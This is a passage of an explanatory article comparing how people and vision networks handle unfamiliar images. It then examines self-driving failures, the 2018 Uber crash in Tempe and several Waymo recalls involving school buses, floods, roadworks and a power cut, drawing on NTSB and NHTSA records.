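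Neither result includes a comparison with people. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on distorted images and found that people did far better. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy or low-contrast photographs. Both people and networks had to choose among 16 categories. The best networks matched or beat people on most of the sets. The size of the training set made the biggest difference, and some of the best networks had trained on hundreds of millions of images.

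This could mean that those networks generalise better, or only that they have already seen more kinds of image. *LAION-C* argues that the older distortions no longer test generalisation, because photographs from the web already include blur, noise and compression faults. It therefore introduces six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from smaller photographs used as tiles. The table shows how accurately one large network chose among 16 categories before and after extra training on images with these distortions.

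| Distortion | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic of other photographs | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers over the object | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The images still contained enough information to recognise most of the objects, and the network could learn to use it, so much of its original failure came from unfamiliarity. But people found these images hard too. The best networks had a large lead over people on images with stickers. On the glitches and mosaics they only matched the best of 19 people, and people did better on the most severe version of the vertical lines. These people could look at each image for 2.5 seconds, while Geirhos's participants had a fifth of a second.

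### Objects in unusual poses

Distortions mostly affect the surface of an image, while turning an object over changes its whole outline. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and networks computer models of 51 kinds of object, upright or rotated, against an empty background. They had to choose between two names, so guessing would score 50%.

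| | Upright | Unusual pose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With no time limit, people needed two seconds on average and were almost never wrong. The vision networks lost a third of their accuracy, even though one had trained on 3.6 billion images. Gemini came close to the human score, and Ollikka and colleagues don't know whether it used a better method or had more suitable training data.

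The choice of images was slightly unfair to networks, because the researchers picked about half of the unusual poses for having fooled another network, EfficientNet. On the poses that EfficientNet got right, people were still nearly perfect and the best vision network scored 82%, so the selection doesn't explain the gap. In other studies, the way images are selected can matter a lot. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers cropped photographs until most people could no longer name the object. The last small cut lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points on average and a machine's by 14, which seemed to show that people depend on details that machines ignore. When other researchers made the cuts at the point where a network began to fail, the network's accuracy dropped more than people's did.

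Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o are now old models. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) finds that recognition errors in difficult scenes had been falling for years before the current kind of model appeared. But results from 2026 still show weaknesses:

- *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested eight models on images that defy common sense. Open models scored 37–45% lower than on normal images, and closed ones about 30% lower. The open models it names are small and no longer new, so its results probably understate what the leading models can do.
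- *DistortBench* (2026) asked which distortion an image contained. The best model scored 61.9%, GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%, and a majority vote among people scored 65.7%. Few images had human answers, so the best model may be as good as people at this.
- *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that a model's size doesn't determine how well it copes with corrupted images.

The gap has therefore closed for many artificial distortions and, in at least one family of models, for unusual poses, but it remains for images that contradict the patterns that models learned in training.

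### Do networks and people fail on the same images?

Equal accuracy can hide very different mistakes. Researchers measure the overlap with error consistency, a version of kappa. If a person and a network are right on fractions *p* and *q* of the images, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a fraction

expected = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

of the images. Error consistency is then

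κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If both are right 80% of the time, the expected overlap is 68%, as it was for the two labellers with independent mistakes. An observed overlap of 76% gives κ = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25, so they fail on the same images somewhat more often than they would by chance.

For *LAION-C*, κ between people and networks ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for much older and weaker networks. The networks in the 2021 tests tended to make the same mistakes as each other, as in the crowd-label experiment by Liu and colleagues. Geirhos and colleagues found that, in many cases, training on more images made these mistakes more like people's. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same human data in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* and found that models trained on both images and text had the most human-like errors overall. Still, people's errors were more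 similar to each other's than to any model's.

Some failures in the study of unusual poses suggest that the networks went wrong because they depended on details, whereas people given only a brief look depended on overall shape. All the networks called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches. People who saw it for 40 milliseconds usually got it right, since nothing with that overall structure could be a matchstick. But many of them mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, while the networks recognised it from the pattern on its surface.

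A self-driving car that makes fewer mistakes than a human driver may therefore still make some that the driver never would. Someone who judges the car only by those failures will overlook the mistakes it avoids that a driver would make.

### How well do people generalise?

People also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In the data that Xu and colleagues used, people did no better than chance in 11 of 65 conditions, each of which combined a type of distortion with a level of severity. People who saw a rotated object for 40 milliseconds were hardly more accurate than the vision networks. This matters for driving, because a driver may get only a glance at something strange. People also recognise an object faster where they expect it, although losing the context hurts them much less than it hurts networks.

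It is also hard to say what is unfamiliar to a person, because people have decades of varied experience rather than a fixed set of training images. An adult who recognises an overturned chair has probably seen hundreds of objects upside down and handled many of them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Madan, 2024) notes that some researchers doubt whether people truly generalise beyond what they have experienced. Madan attributes good generalisation to varied training data, as well as to dataset size and network design.

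If that is right, the human advantage on strange roads may owe a lot to what drivers have learned away from the road. Someone who has never seen a sofa in a traffic lane still knows from moving house that a sofa is heavy and won't move on its own. Human labels contain very little of this knowledge, because the labeller needs it to understand the scene but records only a box and a category.

### Can a network detect that an input is unfamiliar?

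A network that can't classify something correctly might at least signal that something is wrong. The simplest signal is the probability that it gives to its favourite category:

unfamiliarity = 1 − highest probability

This often fails because the probabilities must add up to 1 across the categories on the menu. A network computes a score *z* for each category and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

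probability of category *k* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

A network might classify an image of a road worker crouching in a long orange raincoat with scores of 4 for "traffic cone", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "cyclist", which gives "traffic cone" a probability of about 94%. If the coat were so large and bright that it activated the same features twice as strongly, the scores would double to 8, 2 and 0, because in the final layer they are roughly weighted sums of the features. The probability of "traffic cone" would then rise to 99.7%. The network's confidence would rise even though the coat would be less like any cone in the training data than before, because training shaped that confidence only on images like the training images.

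The toy network that relied on the background has the same problem. When both clues point to the same wrong category, it gives that category a probability of over 99%.

Newer methods do much better at finding unexpected objects on roads. They often train the network on images with foreign objects pasted in, or look for regions that don't fit any known category. Researchers usually measure them by average precision and by the false-positive rate, which is the share of normal pixels a method flags when it is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. On Lost & Found, a test with small obstacles on the road, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 40 for the simple confidence score and 93 for its own method. The false-positive rate fell from 10.4% to 0.06%.

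These methods mostly look for strange textures, though. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, point out that a traffic cone is harmless beside the road and dangerous in the middle of a lane, yet looks equally familiar in both places. They cut roadside objects out of street scenes and pasted them onto the road, then trained a network on over 6,000 such images to flag objects in the wrong place. Its average precision was 96.6 on one standard test of strange objects, but only 77.8 on the Lost & Found test. Mu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the network's dependence on the surrounding layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

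A system can also score well on pixels but have trouble with whole objects. Mask2Anomaly, an older method, has an average precision of 93.3 for the pixels of road obstacles. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that Mask2Anomaly has an F-measure of 69.8 for finding each obstacle as a separate object, and that the paper's own method reaches only 70.1.

Unfamiliar objects have proved harder to detect with lidar. For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded 72 drives past unexpected objects. They had placed some of these on the road themselves, including buckets, chairs and surfboards. A common approach is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that something is unfamiliar. According to *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), this scored 6.9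 out of 100 for average precision, with a false-positive rate of 37%.

False alarms are a problem because unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose one lidar point in 1,000 belongs to such an object. Among 100,000 points, a method with these error rates would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar points and about 37,000 normal ones. About one alarm in 400 would be real, so a car that braked for every alarm could not drive.

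Another way to catch errors is to ask a second model. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models on locating items in images and found that a model run again repeated 64–83% of its errors. In one test, a second run of GPT-6.1 exposed only 4 of its 23 errors, while a different model exposed 14. That still left nine undetected, and models trained on similar images may have learned the same shortcuts from them.

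## What do driving systems' failures in unusual situations show?

When a car meets something strange, its software may fail to recognise an object, recognise it but predict its movement badly, or predict the movement well and still choose the wrong action. Accident investigations and recall notices, most of them published by two US agencies, sometimes give enough detail to show which of these happened. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety. NHTSA's recall notices contain the manufacturer's own account of the defect. For a company that owns its driverless cars, a recall usually means changing their software.

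### The woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lights, but there was no crosswalk where she crossed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system registered.

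| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
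| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her from about 110 metres away, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed her category, it stopped using her earlier positions. It then treated her as stationary or predicted her path from the new category, such as a bicycle in a traffic lane following that lane. Her successive positions would have shown that she was walking across the road, however the software classified her.

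Even if Uber's software had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted her path. It wasn't designed for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk, so it assumed no destination for them. It could still have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had classified her as a pedestrian continuously.

The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and had to build up to that gradually. The car therefore needed roughly 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. Shortly before that point, the software was predicting that a bicycle would stay in the next lane. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the permitted braking could no longer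 prevent the collision, and in that case the software was designed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually.

An operator sat behind the wheel to deal with such failures, but she was looking down towards where she had put her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. Uber also kept the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

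Afterwards, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its category changed, allowed full braking to soften an unavoidable crash, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. None of these changes required the system to recognise pedestrians better.

The situation wasn't especially unusual. People often cross away from crosswalks, and labelling rules for driving data commonly cover someone pushing a bicycle. Uber's training data aren't public, so we can't tell how many such people they included, but the failure to account for jaywalkers was a design gap regardless of the data.

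### Cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on its other side.

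ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses* quotes Waymo's explanation that the school bus's lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's angle. If so, the car lacked information it needed. But a human driver who saw children getting off the bus would probably have guessed that the signals were on.

In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and gave a different cause for a series of similar incidents. Its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive off to clear the road. A person would know that a bus with its stop arm out isn't trying to leave. The system had evidently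 recognised something it should stop for, but another goal overrode the stop.

Waymo installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025, which gave waiting for the bus priority over keeping out of its way. The violations continued:

- The Austin school district reported 19 violations, and according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five of them came after Waymo had written to reassure it on 5 November. Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet.
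- By mid-January the district had counted 24, as Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports. Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses in December.
- On 25 March 2026 a Waymo car passed another Austin bus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

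Neither statement shows whether the correction worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, and almost a year passed between the correction and the query. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60% would have come after the correction, even though the monthly rate would have fallen from about 10 to about 2.5. NHTSA keeps the totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the real rates. Violations may also have gone uncited during the period without citations, and that period included the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

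The August release may not have caused all the earlier incidents. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations from May 2025 onwards. If any of them happened before August, they must have had another cause.

Waymo's cars routinely encounter school buses. The company says they handle thousands of these encounters every week, more safely than human drivers do. Checking this claim requires knowing how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which the regulator NHTSA asked for in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Without that figure, the violations show that the cars sometimes fail, but not whether they fail more often than people do.

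### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the Austin violations shows why it can be hard to assign blame. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

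While stopped, the Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed the bus, and then a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on past the extended stop arms, and the driver behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

The worker made the immediate error. If the car had stayed where it was, it would have obeyed the law when five drivers didn't. But the system also couldn't confidently interpret flashing lights and extended stop arms in good visibility, and it acted on a single answer that contradicted what its cameras presumably showed. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause or explained why the worker gave that answer. The video may have been poor, or the worker may have misjudged a clear picture.

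An attentive and law-abiding driver would have waited in this case, but most of the drivers whom NTSB describes did not, though they may well have known what the stop arms meant. People often assume that a human would have avoided a robotaxi's mistake, and that does not always hold.

Eleven days later, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo as saying that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6. In Waymo's model, an attentive driver would have hit her at about 14. But a careful person who had noticed the school, the other children and the crossing guard might already have been driving more slowly. NHTSA is investigating how the cars should behave around schools, including their speed.

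### Water that the car detected

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The system detected water that the car might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. The flood swept the car into a creek. Electrek (2026) reports that it was the second such event in the city within two weeks.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow without stopping for a possibly impassable flood on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The report leaves the field for the cause blank. The software may have failed to recognise the danger because it underestimated the water's depth, which is hard to judge from the surface. Or it may have had the wrong priority, with a rule that made it slow for water but didn't make it stop, perhaps because stopping on a fast road is dangerous too.

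A sensible driver would turn round, but Electrek points out that people also drive into floods because they misjudge the depth. A person can at least use other clues, such as how far the water has risen up a fence.

The developers must have foreseen floods to some extent, since the software already had a way to detect them. But the recall covers software going back to March 2022, which suggests that the weakness had existed for years before a flood exposed it. Flooded high-speed roads were probably rare in both training and testing.

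Waymo's first remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of such floods. The company also suspended its San Antonio service for weeks, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the notice in May.

### Cones on the motorway

Failures at roadworks led to another recall that summer, of 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise signs for a closed motorway ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way.

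The Phoenix incidents were failures to recognise a sign or what it applied to. In the Bay Area, according to the notice, the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These are very different faults. Software with the first fault might register the cones correctly but steer between them to get away from merging traffic. With the second, it might register each cone but not that the row closed a lane. A passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, which fits either explanation.

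Most drivers would have treated the signs and cones as a barrier, though tired or distracted drivers also enter roadworks. Seven independent drivers would be unlikely to make this mistake in one area on one day. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one makes a mistake in a scene, the next is likely to make it too.

Construction zones are common, so the system had almost certainly encountered many of them, though perhaps not these layouts at motorway speed. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures. The Bay Area incidents came a month later, and Waymo restricted motorway driving again. In June it updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. It began returning cars to motorways on 25 June.

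### San Francisco without traffic lights

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped before junctions with their hazard lights on, and others stopped in the middle, so drivers had to swerve round them.

Waymo had already programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power failure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But a car sometimes sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. This precaution takes little staff time when one light is broken. When hundreds were dark, the requests all came at once, the staff fell behind,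 and cars waited in the road for answers. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some robotaxis blocked others, a problem that is hard to solve if the company treats each car as independent.

A person would probably have noticed the dark shops and street lamps, realised that the power was out, and treated the next dark traffic light the same way as the last. But human drivers were also stuck in the gridlock, which Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes mainly to the scale of the power failure.

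Waymo had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups. It then announced an update that gives cars data on regional power failures, so that they can cross junctions more decisively. Dark traffic lights were therefore not new to the system, but having so many at once was unusual, and testing one junction at a time wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### What caused the failures?

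The table sorts the causes as far as the public record allows.

| Case | Failure to recognise | Failure to grasp what something implies | Wrong priorities | Human error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tempe, 2018 | Never classified her as a pedestrian | Did not predict that she would keep crossing | Delayed braking to avoid false alarms | Operator looked away |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Possible in Atlanta, where the signals may have been hidden | Treated a bus that was loading as one that wanted to leave | Put clearing the road above waiting | None known |
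| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Unsure whether the signals were on | Unclear | Unclear | Remote worker gave the wrong answer |
| Flood, 2026 | No, it detected the water | Likely | Possible | None known |
| Construction zones, 2026 | Yes in Phoenix, possible in the Bay Area | Possible | Possible in the Bay Area | None known |
| Power failure, 2025 | No | Did not connect the dark lights with one power cut | Waited for confirmation while blocking the road | Staff answered too slowly |

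The categories overlap. Driving off to make way for a stationary school bus reflects a wrong priority, but the software would have had no conflict if it had correctly predicted that the bus would stay. Engineers also set the priorities, so one could trace most of the failures in the table to human error.

Only the Tempe and Phoenix cases clearly involve a failure to recognise something, and even in Tempe the more serious fault was how the software handled its changing classifications. A system could match its labellers perfectly on "school bus", "water" and "cone" and still fail in most of these ways, because a label made up of a box and a category doesn't record, for example, that a flood can lift a car.

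These situations seem to have been rare versions or combinations of things the companies had encountered before: a very deep puddle, an awkward row of cones, hundreds of broken lights instead of one. We can't be sure without the training data, but distribution shift can cause such failures even when nothing in the scene is completely new.

### Missing understanding, or faults that updates can remove?

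These cases may show that the system lacks understanding. It may have learned to stop for a school bus without learning that the stop protects children, so a small change elsewhere in the software can make it drive on. The failures may instead be rare faults with specific causes. Electrek calls the flood recall equivalent to a bug fix that reaches every vehicle at once, whereas human drivers have to learn from their mistakes one at a time.

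If the failures are ordinary faults, a good update should nearly end incidents of that kind. If they occur because the systems lack understanding, an update should stop one version of the mistake, but similar ones should keep appearing.

The construction-zone failures fit the second prediction better. Waymo responded to cars that had missed ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and a month later other cars drove between cones in California. The July version of the recall notice came only a week after the cars began returning to motorways, so it can't show whether the June update worked better. The school-bus violations also continued after the fix, though the one on 12 January happened in a different way, through the remote worker. The remedies for the flood and the power failure partly avoided the problem, by keeping cars away from floods and sending them information about power cuts. They may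 prevent a repetition, but they don't help a car assess a flood that nobody forecast.

However, the first reading poorly explains when the school-bus fault appeared. By Waymo's account, the cars began driving off only after a particular software release. A system that had never learned how to behave around school buses should have failed in this way earlier. If Waymo's report of no citations since March reflects its cars' behaviour, repeated corrections also seem to have eventually worked, although the first was not enough.

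A failure also doesn't prove that a system lacks understanding. The five human drivers who passed the bus in Austin presumably understood that children might be crossing. Similarly, one component of a system might represent the danger correctly while another gives it too little weight.

The record therefore doesn't show that one update reliably removes a problem, but it is compatible with slower progress through many corrections. Whether that is good enough depends on how quickly developers fix failures compared with how quickly new variants appear, and neither rate is public. Waymo's cars still crash less often overall than the average driver, so these failures have been too rare or too mild to cancel that advantage. None of the school-bus incidents in Waymo's recall notice caused a collision, and the car in the flood was empty.

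Updates can also spread faults. The August 2025 release put the school-bus fault into roughly 3,000 cars within weeks, faster than any bad habit could spread among human drivers. Companies can reduce this risk by installing new software on a few cars first, but a small trial may miss a fault that appears only in rare situations.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman asks when a company should stop operating after its cars have repeatedly broken the law. Waymo took its cars off motorways while it worked on the construction-zone problem, but it refused the Austin school district's request to keep them off the roads while school buses were running. Temporarily withdrawing the cars would have protected the students whether the cars lacked understanding or only needed another software update.
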